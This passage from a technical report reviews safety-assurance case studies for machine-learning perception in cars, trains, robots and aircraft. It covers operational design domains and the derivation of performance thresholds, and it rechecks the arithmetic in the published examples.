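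The published figures suggest that some confusion remained. The team's definition of a false negative excludes pedestrians with badly fitting boxes, and the verification results include more than 500 of those. Yet the true positives and false negatives add up to 202,712, exactly the number of images that contain a pedestrian. The evaluation program apparently counted the pedestrians with badly fitting boxes as false negatives too.

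### Tests of the whole brake and the error log

The team then tested the complete system in the simulator. The team had identified 2,430 combinations of pedestrian, position, speed and angle, and used a program to reduce them to 25 scenarios in which every pair of values occurs at least once. They added 13 scenarios with shapes, then ran all 38 again with their numerical values randomly shifted by up to 10%. The simulator automatically recorded whether the car braked and whether it hit anyone.

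In the 25 original pedestrian scenarios, SMIRK braked at the first possible frame. It still hit the pedestrian in two of them, because the person started only 15 or 20 metres away. It never braked for a shape. Three of the authors then met online and decided that SMIRK had passed the tests of the two main requirements. The construction worker appeared in four of the 25 scenarios, and SMIRK braked for him each time, so the system tests did not reveal the weakness found in the larger set of images.

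The log of erroneous behaviour that AMLAS requires has three main entries. The detector does worse with people at the edge of the picture and with distant children, and the out-of-distribution detector is unreliable at close range.

The third entry shows how people can improve a design by examining errors. Engineers used a program to plot how well the autoencoder had rebuilt each object at different distances, and saw from the plots that it could not separate cylinders from pedestrians at close range. They attribute this to the small number of close-up images in the training data. After weighing four options, they decided to switch the autoencoder off for anything nearer than 10 metres.

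The log contains no mention of the construction worker, although road workers belong to the ODD and he accounts for 92% of the misses that the out-of-distribution detector added. In a car, such an error could last as long as he was in view, because once SMIRK rejects an object, it keeps rejecting it. The published results include all the relevant numbers, which the team computed for each slice, but somebody still has to notice them and investigate the cause.

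### What one simulated case can show

SMIRK shows that a team can complete every part of AMLAS for a narrow task. Outsiders can also check the result line by line, which is how the discrepancies above were found. SMIRK is much weaker evidence of the effort a car maker would face, because the team chose ideal conditions, and Borg and colleagues expect data management and deployment to change most in a real vehicle.

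The case also leaves out work that a manufacturer would have to do. According to RISE, the Swedish research institute that hosts the code, the case covers only the new problems that ML creates. The project assumed that the surrounding development met ISO 26262 and gave no assurance for the external tools it used, so nobody had to qualify the labelling scripts or the test software. RISE forbids using SMIRK in a real vehicle.

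Some of the labour was unrelated to AMLAS. The industrial partners were very reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest liability, and Borg and colleagues warn that legal discussions can halt a project. The team therefore removed most traces of which partner had done what. Finding somebody to store the 185 gigabytes of data also took long negotiations.

The paper does not report how many hours any of this work took. The two years it reports cover the programming as well as the safety case, and it does not say how much of that time each of the ten authors spent on SMIRK. Without a record of who did what, an outsider cannot reconstruct the effort.

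### A robot arm and a driverless train

Work on real equipment depends more on people examining images. *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues) describes a system from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, that stops a robot arm when a person comes near. The team filmed the scenes in its own laboratory and had the images labelled in-house. In 2,520 frames, including many difficult cases, the detector missed 1,897 of 7,532 labelled people, or about 25%.

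Their requirement allows fewer than $10^{-5}$ dangerous failures per hour. They propose to combine nine consecutive frames, so that the system fails only if it misses the person in all nine:

$$0.2518^9 \approx 4 \times 10^{-6} < 10^{-5}$$

As they point out, this holds only if the misses are independent, as a majority vote over frames also requires. Two of the failures they show, a person bending down to tie a shoe and another hidden behind a box they were carrying, could last much longer than nine frames. The calculation also compares a probability per group of nine frames with a limit per hour. At an assumed ten frames a second, an hour contains 4,000 such groups, so even with independent misses the system would fail about 0.016 times per hour if someone were always present, which is more than a thousand times the limit.

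Kurzidem and colleagues write that many steps still require manual work, including creating the operational design domain (ODD), choosing metrics, and visually inspecting misses and false positives. They don't report how many hours these steps take. They propose non-AI motion detection for people in unusual poses and several cameras for hidden people, but testing either would require another round of the same work.

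A larger German project, safe.trAIn, dealt with obstacle detection for a driverless regional train. Railway News' *Driverless Trains* (2022) puts its budget at €23 million, shared by Siemens and 16 partners, but that covered the whole project, not just the safety argument. The partners created an example safety case, limited to certain functions and AI-specific questions, and had it assessed.

The argument works through a list of 22 AI safety concerns, which are known weaknesses of AI that could make a system unsafe. *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) reports how far the project got with each. The project had measurements for seven of them, including wrong labels and lack of robustness, and a program can repeat many of these measurements for every new version. Some, such as three-dimensional histograms of data quality, still need an expert to interpret them.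 Another ten concerns depend on reviews, documentation, established engineering practice or tests on the hardware and in the field. Software can write part of the documentation but cannot generate the reviews.

The project could not show that it had dealt with four of the five remaining concerns: the gap between synthetic and real data, rare situations, uncertainty, and changes in the data over time. It dismissed the fifth, that the things to be detected might change, because people will not evolve during the lifetime of a train. The gap between synthetic and real data matters most for SMIRK, whose images all came from a simulator. Zeller and Schnitzer also call SMIRK's safety argument huge and doubt that anyone can tell whether it is complete.

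How much work such an argument takes depends partly on numbers that the project's method leaves open. Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, apply the method to three concerns for the component that finds the track. They suggest that a human inspector review more than x% of the labels and that at least n independent experts approve design decisions. Each project that uses the method has to set x and n itself. For a dataset of 100,000 labels, raising x from 5 to 50 increases the number to review from about 5,000 to about 50,000.

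Another part of safe.trAIn came close to measuring labour. In *safe.trAIn*, Weiß, Drabek and colleagues describe a metric called visual inspection coverage. Analysts examine a model's errors with ScrutinAI, a tool for selecting groups of images and looking at individual cases. The metric is the person-hours they have spent divided by the hours they were expected to need. If they find an unacceptable weakness, the score is set to 0.

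The analysts examined an interim version of the train's person detector, which found only 849 of 4,995 people in a set of railway images. Some false positives arose because the model's boxes differed in style from the labelled ones, and others were railway equipment mistaken for people. The model also did badly in city streets, which the analysts suggested excluding from the ODD. Many people in the images were tiny or far from the track, so the analysts asked safety engineers to decide whom the train needs to detect.

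The model scored 0 because of the weaknesses. The score would have been the same however long the analysts took to find them, and Weiß and colleagues report neither the hours spent nor the hours expected.

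## Case reports on describing the operating conditions

The SMIRK team could describe its ODD in a few sentences because it excluded other traffic, bad weather and darkness. A car on public roads meets all of these, and its makers have to state which of them the system can handle and within what limits.

### Conditions, ranges and dependencies

An ODD usually starts from a taxonomy, a list of conditions sorted into groups and subgroups. ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023), the international standard for describing the ODDs of vehicles that drive themselves under limited conditions, has three main groups. Scenery covers things that stay in place, such as lanes and junctions. Environmental conditions include weather, light, airborne particles and data connections. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself. The developer goes through the taxonomy and states what the ODD includes, excludes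 and allows only under further conditions. According to ISO, no practical ODD will cover everything that can occur on the road, so the vehicle needs a fallback manoeuvre for when it leaves the ODD.

Two publications from 2025 help teams write an operational design domain (ODD). BSI's *Operational design domain* (2025) turns PAS 1883, a British taxonomy from 2020 that influenced the ISO standard, into a practical guide to applying that standard. OpenODD 1.0.0, released in April by the standards association ASAM, is a set of machine-readable formats. A team can, for example, write an ODD as a spreadsheet and convert it into YAML, a plain-text format of names and values (ASAM, 2025).

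Somebody still has to decide which conditions belong on the list. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, did this for an automated valet parking system. They first drew a graph of the system's abilities and linked each ability to the conditions it depends on. Detecting an obstacle, for instance, depends on the weather, sun angle and lighting. They then used a fault tree to break down one hazard, a collision with a pedestrian hidden by an object, into the events that could cause it. This gave them measurable attributes, and they set ranges for these in line with an industry guide. For example, rain is moderate between 0.25 and 0.77 centimetres an hour, and the thickest of five grades of fog means visibility below 60 metres.

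Dependencies between conditions are harder to state than the range of each condition. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, consider some ranges fairly obvious but the connections "almost impossible to define beforehand", especially if they involve something as complex as the weather. For example, the right landing speed for an aircraft depends on weather and visibility, and a table with one minimum and one maximum per condition cannot express this dependency. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) says that a tree of groups and subgroups is not enough either, and calls for more general structures that capture logical relationships.

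Even a short rule can have unexpected consequences. *VeriODD* (Rafie, Schindler and Rausch, 2025) gives an example ODD for a parking assistant. It excludes surfaces with puddles or snow, but only if the parking place is on the shoulder or partly in the car's own lane. A snow-covered place anywhere else can therefore be inside the ODD, whether or not the engineers intended this. The VeriODD tool translates such rules into formal logic and passes them to a solver, a program that checks whether the rules contradict each other and whether a given situation satisfies them. The tool correctly puts a snow-covered place on the shoulder outside the ODD, but it cannot check whether the rule about snow is the right one.

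Rafie and colleagues describe translating an ODD by hand as slow and error-prone, but they do not time it. They instead measured the program, with 145 tests of its translations and runs on up to 5,000 situations.

Descriptions in ordinary language leave more room for disagreement. Hildebrandt, Woodlief and Elbaum, in *ODD-diLLMma*, read the published limits of ten driving systems from comma.ai, GMC and Tesla. Some excluded "rain" and others only "heavy rain". Each researcher then made 16,500 judgements, comparing 1,500 images with 11 conditions in the description of openpilot, comma.ai's driver assistance system. Their judgements differed, so they met, agreed on rules and went through all the images again. They still had to count a picture of a hiking trail as inside the ODD, because nothing in the description excluded it.

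### Six conditions and 74,304 cells

Clearer limits reduce such disagreements, but the team also needs data for every condition it lists. The amount of data needed grows quickly, as a worked example from BSI shows. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) applies ISO/PAS 8800 to a component that detects stop signs and other road signs. The component has to reach its required accuracy across six features, and Richard Hawkins, who is also the first author of AMLAS, calls even this list simplified.

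| Feature | Levels | Combinations so far |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | None, low, medium, high | 4 |
| Fog | None, low, medium, high | 16 |
| Angle of glare | None, 0, 30, 60 | 64 |
| Ambient light | Normal, bright, dark | 192 |
| Part of the sign hidden | None, 10%, 50% | 576 |
| Damage to the sign | None, minor, severe | 1,728 |

The data set has 43 classes of sign, and Hawkins wants the features represented in all of them. That makes 1,728 × 43 = 74,304 cells, each a combination of conditions for one class, but there are only about 52,000 images. If every class had the same number of images, as another requirement specifies, there would be about 1,200 images of stop signs for 1,728 combinations. The list also has no entry for snow. Adding it with four levels would raise the total to 297,216 cells.

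The requirement covers only "viable" combinations, so a team can reduce the number by ruling some out. If it decides that glare cannot occur in high fog or in the dark, 1,080 combinations and 46,440 cells remain, which is fewer cells than there are images. But oncoming headlights can dazzle a camera at night, so ruling out glare in the dark is right only if "glare" means sunlight. Hawkins does not say who makes such decisions. Under ISO 34503 the developer defines the ODD, so its own engineers, who also have to find the missing images, would normally make them.

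Another way to shrink the task is to cover every pair of levels, as the SMIRK team did for its system tests. The six features have only 183 such pairs, but covering them would not meet the requirement as written and could miss dangers that arise only when three conditions combine. In Hawkins's example, the team asked domain experts which combinations are especially hard for human drivers or earlier automated systems, and added images of them to the verification data. One such combination was fog, a partly hidden sign and low light.

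To find the gaps, the team has to know which conditions each image shows. For 52,000 images and six features, people have to make 312,000 entries by hand, unless a program or a weather record supplies them. Rabe argues in *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs* that current safety standards do too little to help developers link data sets to an ODD.

In the stop-sign example, the analysis found too few images with high levels of rain. A shortage in a single feature like this is easier to notice than a missing combination of features. For example, a data set can include many images with rain and many with damaged signs, but none that show a damaged sign in the rain.

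The team filled the gap with synthetic images. Simple mathematical models added fog to existing pictures, and generative AI added glare and rain. People then checked a random sample of the AI-generated images for relevance and accuracy. Hawkins does not give the sample size. High rain occurs in 432 of the 1,728 combinations, so a reviewer who looked at 300 high-rain images would miss at least 132 of those combinations. If the generator drew rain badly only on damaged signs, the reviewer might not see the problem. The check also depends on the reviewer's idea of realistic rain, and a picture that convinces a person may still differ from what the car's camera would record.

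The test results can lead the team to revise the ODD. Tests with simulated haze showed that the chosen model met its accuracy requirement up to a haze level of 0.5. If that is not enough, the team may have to restrict the whole system to a certain level of fog. Someone then has to convert 0.5 on the haze scale into metres of visibility, because a car on the road cannot determine from that number or the word "medium" when to stop using the system.

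### Deriving an ODD from records

Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center collect records of a system in operation and compute the ODD from them, instead of listing conditions first and then looking for data. Each record is a point whose coordinates are the measured conditions, such as altitude and speed.

The program first sets some records aside for later calibration. It then merges records that are too close together for the instruments to distinguish, so that repeated measurements of one state do not count as extra evidence. The remaining points are called anchors. Around each one the program places a bell-shaped curve, which is 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance. For a single condition, the curve around anchor $x_i$ and the combined affinity, a score for how well the data support the point $x$, are

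$$\alpha_i(x)=\exp\left(-\frac{(x-x_i)^2}{2\sigma_i^2}\right), \qquad \alpha(x)=1-\prod_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(1-\alpha_i(x)\bigr)$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the width of the curve and $N$ is the number of anchors. With several conditions, the exponent has one such term per condition. The second formula works like the probability that at least one of several independent events occurs, so the affinity never exceeds 1, however many anchors are nearby.

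For example, if two anchors are at 0 and 2, each with width 1, the point $x = 1$ is one unit from both, and each curve gives it an affinity of $e^{-1/2} = 0.61$. Its combined affinity is $1 - 0.39^2 = 0.85$. The point $x = 4$ gets 0.14 from the nearer anchor and almost nothing from the other, so its combined affinity is 0.14. With a threshold of 0.5, the first point would be inside the ODD and the second outside.

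The program computes each curve's width from the spacing of the anchors. It gives anchors with close neighbours wide curves, which cover the gaps between them, and isolated anchors narrow ones, so a single stray record cannot add a large area to the ODD.

The program calculates the threshold from the calibration records it set aside. People first choose how often the ODD may wrongly exclude a genuine operating state. With a tolerance of 10% and 99 calibration records, the program uses the tenth-lowest affinity as the threshold. A new record from the same source then has at most a 10% chance of falling outside the ODD. A tolerance of 1% requires at least 99 calibration records, and 0.1% requires at least 999.

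People set a maximum affinity, below the threshold, for any recorded states they know to be outside the ODD. Before calibrating the threshold, the program finds the outside sample with the highest affinity, narrows the curve that contributes most to that affinity, and repeats this until every outside sample's affinity is below the maximum. Christensen and colleagues prove that the process always ends.

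Suppose the point $x = 1$ in the example is known to be dangerous and its affinity may be at most 0.1. If each step halves the square of a curve's width, the program takes six steps, three for each anchor, to lower the affinity from 0.85 to 0.04. But the affinity at $x = 0.5$ also falls, from 0.92 to 0.37, so with a threshold of 0.5 that point leaves the ODD too, although nobody reported a problem there. This side effect was small in tests on artificial data, where it removed at most 5% of the valid points in the ODD.

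### The aviation test

Christensen and colleagues tried the method on two preliminary versions of a collision avoidance system for aircraft. One advises pilots to climb or descend, and the other advises them to turn. Earlier research had fixed the range of conditions for each, so the team could compare the computed ODD with a known one at a million test points per system. In the table, precision and recall count accepted test points instead of predicted boxes.

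| | Vertical system | Horizontal system |
|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 622,110 | 385,925 |
| Test points inside the known ODD | 78.9% | 73.8% |
| Threshold for 10% false exclusion | 0.9923 | 0.9861 |
| Precision at that threshold | Above 0.99 | Above 0.99 |
| Recall at that threshold | 0.592 | 0.461 |

The method wrongly included almost nothing, but it excluded about 41% of the known ODD for the first system and 54% for the second. These exclusions do not break the 10% limit on false exclusion, because the limit applies only to new records from the same source, and the recorded flights had never entered large parts of the known ODD.

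More records of the same kind would not have raised recall. At the lowest threshold tested, the vertical system's recall was 0.633 with all 622,110 anchors and almost the same with a random 5,000. To cover the rest of the ODD, someone would have to collect records under other conditions or judge those conditions safe on other grounds.

Each aviation experiment took 11 to 14 hours on one computer. Christensen and colleagues do not report how long people spent preparing the data. They describe the calculation as fully automatic once certain inputs are documented, and most of these inputs are decisions or data that people have to provide:

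- the conditions to record, with the resolution of each measurement
- the records, sorted into those inside and those outside the ODD
- the maximum affinity for the outside samples
- the tolerated rate of false exclusion

The first item can go wrong in ways that only someone familiar with the system would notice. The horizontal system records the direction of the other aircraft as an angle from −180° to 180°. Directions of 179° and −179° are two degrees apart, but the formula treats them as 358 degrees apart.

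A camera-based detector would need more preparation because a person or another program has to estimate rain, glare and occlusion from each image, whereas an aircraft's instruments already supply altitude and speed as numbers. A condition that nobody records, such as the reflective clothing in ADAC's tests, cannot appear in the result.

### Whether recorded conditions are safe

Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that many records from one set of conditions mean only that the system has often operated there, not that it is safe there. The ODD includes unsafe conditions that appear in the data and leaves out safe ones that do not.

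The openpilot images suggest that sorting images before computing an ODD from them would matter in practice. Hildebrandt and colleagues took 500 images from each of two data sets published by comma.ai and found that 46.4% and 42.4% of them were outside the company's own ODD, most often because they showed intersections. A program that computed the ODD from all of these images would include intersections in it.

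Those percentages probably overstate the problem for the full data sets, because half of each sample was images on which three versions of the software differed by more than 45 degrees in steering angle. Such images made up only 2% of all the material. Among the images on which the versions agreed to within one degree, 23.6% and 11.2% were outside the ODD, which is still a lot to sort out by hand.

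The images also show that being inside an ODD does not guarantee good performance. Of the images with the large steering differences, 30.8% in one data set and 26.4% in the other met all 11 conditions. In each of these cases, at least one version of the software had presumably made a serious mistake.

Adding outside samples helps only with dangers that somebody already knows about. In one aviation experiment, the team declared that the vertical system's ODD excludes cases where two aircraft are within 300 feet of each other in altitude and eight seconds or less from their closest approach. Without any outside samples, the computed ODD wrongly included 4.2% of new test points from this region. With 62,192 outside samples, it included 0.55%, but people had drawn the region's boundaries beforehand. An unsafe region with no outside samples could remain in the ODD.

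Recording outcomes along with the conditions might work better. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance simulated their parking system and learned limits from the results using decision trees, which split data by a series of yes-or-no questions. These limits are based on whether the system remained safe, so they address the objection more directly.

But the published rules still need an engineer's attention. One rule puts a car outside the ODD if it travels faster than 43.79 km/h in certain light and visibility. Another puts a car inside the ODD under the same conditions if it travels faster than 56.64 km/h and the rain does not exceed 1.84 centimetres an hour, a limit that allows some heavy rain. The rules contradict each other for a car doing 60 km/h on a dry day, because both apply. If the first rule was meant to apply only up to 56.64 km/h, the contradiction disappears, but the car would then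 be allowed to drive at 60 km/h and not at 50. A consistency checker could find the contradiction, but it would take someone who knows about braking to question the corrected version.

Christensen and colleagues offer the computed ODD as one piece of evidence in a safety case. It cannot replace the experts' judgement of what is safe, but it can show them which claims no data support, as it did for large parts of the aircraft systems' known ranges. It can also run as a monitor that warns the operator when the affinity falls, before the system leaves familiar conditions.

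### What language models have done with ODDs

Language models could take over some of the reading and writing. Hildebrandt and colleagues tested them on a related task, checking images against an existing ODD. They turned each of openpilot's conditions into a yes-or-no question, such as whether the road is at an intersection, and put the questions to GPT-4V, a 2023 model that could interpret images. They also tested Vicuna, an open model from the same period.

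Hildebrandt and colleagues wanted to help developers find failures inside the operational design domain (ODD), since the system should have handled these. In one data set, 77 of the 250 failure images were inside the ODD. GPT-4V picked out 25 images for review, and 19 of them were inside it. A person looking at 25 images at random would find about eight. The researchers report this as a 147% gain in efficiency, but they did not time anyone, and the figure compares the model with an assumed reviewer who finds these failures at a constant rate.

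The model also missed the other 58 failures inside the ODD, so a team that needed all of them would still have had to check the remaining 225 images. Its main weakness was that it often answered "unsure". Much stronger models have appeared since, and these error rates are a poor guide to what they would miss.

A test from September 2025 came closer to drafting. In *Specifying Operational Design Domain in Autonomous Driving for Comprehensive Data Evaluation*, Barzamini and colleagues (2025) used AI models to turn vague ODD attributes into more detailed specifications and then to check whether two common driving data sets contained what the specifications described. For example, the system classified an extended set of variants of the broad term "lane markings" with an accuracy of up to 96.8%, and types of road user with up to 97.8%. Experts who assessed the specifications found them less ambiguous.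 The percentages measure how well the system recognised things in images, not whether the specifications included every condition that matters for safety.

In *Automated Generation of Test Scenarios for Autonomous Driving Using LLMs*, Danso and Büker (2025) used language models for the next step, turning a detailed ODD description into test scenarios. In both systems, the models worked from conditions that people had already chosen. If people left out a relevant condition, such as reflective clothing, the error could carry over into the more detailed specification or the tests, where it would be harder to notice because the text looks complete.

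## Case reports on choosing metrics and thresholds

After describing the operating conditions, a team has to decide how well the component must perform in them. The SMIRK team took its 93% threshold from a worked example and chose its fitness function partly because an assessor could understand it. Other teams have tried to derive their thresholds from the harm they want to prevent, and some published enough of the arithmetic for an outsider to check it.

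### Why a limit on harm does not fix a test score

A safety target usually limits how often something dangerous may happen per hour of driving, while testing a model on a set of images gives the share it got right. To convert one into the other, engineers need to know how often the car meets the situation in question, how many images in a row the model can get wrong before anyone is in danger, whether other parts of the car can compensate, and whether errors come singly or in runs. A formula can combine these facts, but it can't provide them or determine how much harm is acceptable.

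Testing the target directly is hardly possible. To be 95% confident that a car fails less than once in 100 million hours, a team would need about 300 million hours of driving without a failure.

Guidance documents leave manufacturers to convert system safety requirements into metrics for the machine learning component. *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025) finds little work that derives requirements for these components systematically, and says that AMLAS gives no detailed method for doing so. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem et al., 2025), whose co-authors include engineers from Mercedes-Benz and MAN, finds the same gap in ISO/PAS 8800, which assumes that somebody has already written the requirements for the whole system and does not connect them to the AI model's metrics.

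### Keeping a car in its lane

Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, tried to make that connection for a function that keeps a car in the middle of its lane on a US highway. A learned model detects the lane markings in each camera frame, a tracker uses them to estimate the car's distance from the lane's centre, and a controller steers. The car is 1.8 metres wide and travels at a constant 31 metres per second (112 km/h) in a lane 3.7 metres wide.

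The table shows the derivation from the whole car down to the model. Accuracy here is the share of frames the model gets right, including frames in which it correctly detects nothing.

| What the figure limits | Published figure | Kind of step | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car leaving its safe area | Below 10⁻⁸ per hour | Judgement | Risk budgets from earlier work |
| Failures of the perception system | 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour | Assumption | Published failure rates of components |
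| Error in the estimated sideways position | Above 0.66 m for at most 143 frames in a row | Calculation | The safe area within the lane |
| Steering by old detections when new ones are missing | At most 0.94 seconds | Calculation | Not explained |
| Growth of the error probability | 5% per frame | Assumption | Meant to be conservative |
| Accuracy according to the error model | At least 0.973 | Calculation | The two rows on position error and growth |
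| Accuracy as adopted | At least 0.889 | Judgement | Other safeguards and test results |
| Recall and precision | Above 0.910 and 0.995 | Calculation | Limits on each kind of error |
| Mean squared error of detected markings | Below 0.66 m | Judgement | Reuse of the position limit |

The team also made smaller judgements, such as setting a threshold of 30 centimetres to keep the model from treating debris or scraps of paint as lane markings. It expects to adjust this figure after tests. All the model's thresholds apply to only one part of the ODD. For other parts (rain, for example), ML engineers, safety engineers and domain experts would have to agree on which conditions matter and extend the requirements.

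### Recalculating the lane-centring figures

The 0.94 seconds is probably the time the car needs to move 0.66 metres sideways. The maximum acceleration in the case study is 3 m/s². If the car accelerates at that rate for half the distance and slows at the same rate for the other half, it takes $2\sqrt{0.66/3} = 0.94$ seconds.

The accuracy of 0.973 comes from a model of how errors persist. Because consecutive frames look alike, Shahbeigi and colleagues let the error probability $p$ grow by 5% with each frame and require the probability of 143 wrong frames in a row to stay below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. The published result follows if one multiplies the probabilities together:

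$$\prod_{i=0}^{142} p \times 1.05^{\,i} < 6\times10^{-10} \quad\Rightarrow\quad p < 0.027$$

But a probability cannot exceed 1, and these factors pass 1 after about 75 frames. The last one is about 27. Other assumptions about persistence give very different thresholds:

| Assumption about errors in consecutive frames | Minimum accuracy |
|---|---|
| Independent of each other | 0.14 |
| Probability grows by 5% per frame but stops at 1 | 0.76 |
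| Probability grows by 3% per frame, without a stop | 0.89 |
| Probability grows by 5% per frame, without a stop (as published) | 0.973 |
| Error persists with certainty once it starts | 0.9999999994 |

The accuracy threshold depends mainly on the growth factor, which is an assumption, and very little on the safety target. If the limit of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ were ten times looser, the published formula would lower the required accuracy only from 0.9730 to 0.9726.

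The units also do not match. The formula limits the probability for one run of 143 frames, while the targets for the car and its perception system are per hour. The other figures imply 100 frames a second, so an hour contains about 2,500 such runs. At 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per run, the probability would add up to 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, 150 times the limit for the whole car.

Shahbeigi and colleagues then adopt 0.889 instead of the calculated 0.973. They explain that they balanced the calculated figure against other safeguards in the car and offline test results, but give no calculation for the difference. The lower threshold allows errors in 11.1% of frames, about four times the 2.7% from the error model.

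The recall and precision thresholds still use the 2.7%, along with a limit of 79.8% on the share of frames without any detection. The 79.8% follows from 94 frames in a row (0.94 seconds), but only if the frames are independent. With the 5% growth, it would be 8.3%. Together, the two limits guarantee a recall of only 0.882 and a precision of 0.866. The published 0.910 and 0.995 follow if misses make up at most 2% of frames and false detections at most 0.1%, so the team may have used those limits.

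Any model that meets the recall and precision thresholds has an accuracy of at least 0.906, so the accuracy threshold of 0.889 is redundant. Such a model could still be wrong in 9.4% of frames, well above 2.7%.

The last requirement compares a mean squared error, which is in square metres, with a length of 0.66 metres. If the limit is 0.66 square metres, it allows a typical error of 0.81 metres, because $\sqrt{0.66} = 0.81$. To keep the typical error below 0.66 metres, the limit would have to be 0.44 square metres. Even then, the average could stay below the limit despite a dangerous run of large errors. Suppose the markings are 1 metre out of place in 150 consecutive frames and 0.1 metres out in the other 9,850. The mean squared error is only 0.025 square metres, although the car has steered by markings 1 metre out of place for a second and a half.

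A reviewer can find these problems without special software but needs to understand both the car and the statistics. The links between requirements were all in place, so a program that checked only whether each requirement had a parent would have found nothing wrong.

Shahbeigi and colleagues acknowledge that a threshold alone cannot deal with a failure that persists until somebody corrects it. Developers have to eliminate such failures, and if validation finds a reproducible one, the team has to repeat the safety process. Since a trained network normally gives the same output for the same image, almost any failure is reproducible in the narrow sense, so people have to look at the failed frames and decide which point to a wider weakness.

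### Three stop-sign requirements in one score

In the stop-sign example, whose data set had too little rain, Hawkins starts from the number of signs that the car may miss per 1,000 miles. He combines this with the number of signs it will meet, the number of frames in which it sees each one and the distance it needs to stop. This leads to three requirements for the component:

- It must detect a stop sign on the car's path, in the correct location, in 95% of frames where one is within 80 metres.
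- It must report no stop sign in more than 99% of frames where there is none.
- It must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

Hawkins does not publish the permitted number of misses, so an outsider cannot recalculate the 95%. The figure for false detections also relies on later components in the car to filter out errors. At an assumed 30 frames a second, a 1% error rate would produce a false stop sign about every three seconds.

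He then replaces all three requirements with one, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This makes it easy to compare many candidate models, but the new threshold does not follow from the old ones. For example, a detector that finds 90% of the signs without any false detections, and never finds the rest, has an average precision of 0.90 and passes, although it misses the 95% requirement.

A detector can also meet the first two of the original requirements but fail the combined one. Suppose a test has 1,000 frames with a sign and 19,000 without. The detector finds 950 of the signs and reports about 106 false ones, which is 0.6% of the frames without a sign. If its precision is 0.9 at every cut-off up to a recall of 0.95, its average precision is only about 0.86.

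Hawkins says that the team still has to justify the choice of 0.90. This includes calculating distances from the video images and showing that a box that overlaps too little with the labelled one also breaks the 1.2-metre limit. The team also chooses the final model from the candidates that no other candidate beats on both misses and false detections. There are usually several, so someone has to decide whether a missed stop sign is worse than an unnecessary stop, and by how much.

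### A runway sign and two different limits

An aviation example has a derivation that is easier to check. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, considers a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a No Entry sign. The earlier safety assessment allows the learned component a failure probability of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. The component examines 12 images and confirms a sign if its network finds it in at least six, so it fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more. If the network misses a sign in any one image with probability $p$, and the images are independent, the probability of failure is

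$$\sum_{i=7}^{12}\binom{12}{i}\,p^{\,i}(1-p)^{12-i}$$

This reaches the limit at $p = 0.124$. Pai chooses $p = 0.1$, which gives 5 × 10⁻⁵ and requires a recall of at least 0.9.

Pai concedes that consecutive images are not independent, but argues that engineers can still use the formula to set the requirement, provided that they do not use it to verify the finished component. His caution is justified, because a network could find nine out of ten signs in every image and never find the tenth, perhaps a faded one. Its recall would be 0.9, but the component would miss one sign in ten, 500 times the limit. Tests on whole image sequences would expose this weakness. To show directly with 95% confidence that the component meets the limit, a team would need about 15,000 independent encounters with signs and no failures.

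Pai also calculates how many images a team needs to estimate the network's error rate. He allows a deviation of half the gap between 0.124 and 0.1, which requires 26,393 independent images. If he allowed the whole gap, about 6,600 would be enough. Choosing the smaller deviation as a safety margin therefore quadruples the number of images to collect and label.

An earlier team working on the same system allowed the network to miss a sign in 19% of images and required five detections to confirm a sign. Pai's formula gives a failure probability of 4 × 10⁻⁴ for those values, twice the limit. Pai attributes the difference to the earlier team's less exact statistical model and weak reasons for choosing its values.

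Two attempts at the same system are unusual. Each of the other cases comes from a single team that also devised or promoted the method, so these cases cannot show whether other engineers would reach similar thresholds. They also do not show whether a vehicle that met the thresholds would be safe in service, because nobody has compared the thresholds with accident records. None of the three case reports includes the number of hours the work took.

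### Requirement templates

Templates can make some omissions easier to notice. An ordinary requirement for the lane-centring model might be that, when lane markings are visible, the detector shall pass their positions to the tracker. Shahbeigi and colleagues point out that this omits how accurate the positions must be and how often the detector may fail. Their template has eight slots: the context, the condition, the metric, the relation (such as "less than"), the acceptance criterion, the number of inputs, the probability of failure and the confidence. An empty slot means that somebody still has a decision to make. They have not yet worked out how to fill in the confidence slot.

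Their template builds on FRET, a tool that turns structured English into formal logic that other programs can analyse. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025) extends FRET to requirements with probabilities and tries it on an aviation system. One requirement is that the system must detect a runway incursion at the next time step with a probability above 99%. Another is that a detector must notice an incursion within ten time units with a probability above 99.99%. The tool saves engineers the work of writing the formal logic, but they still have to supply the probabilities and explain why they differ.

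Language models could suggest the content of requirements as well. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda from October, proposes that they draft requirements from regulations, incident reports and other documents. Formal checks, test evidence and human review would then establish whether the drafts are valid. The agenda still describes specification as a bottleneck, because much of what people expect of a system is not written down.

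### Metrics that weigh errors by danger

The metric in a requirement may treat harmless and dangerous errors alike, however carefully a team words the requirement. In an invented example, a test set has 100 pedestrians, with 20 close to the car and in its lane and 80 farther away. Each detector tested on it produces five false positives. Weighted recall gives each nearby pedestrian either two or ten times the weight of a distant one.

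| Detector | Nearby people found | Distant people found | Recall | Weighted recall (nearby counts 2) | Weighted recall (nearby counts 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 of 20 | 70 of 80 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| B | 10 of 20 | 80 of 80 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| C | 16 of 20 | 80 of 80 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.86 |

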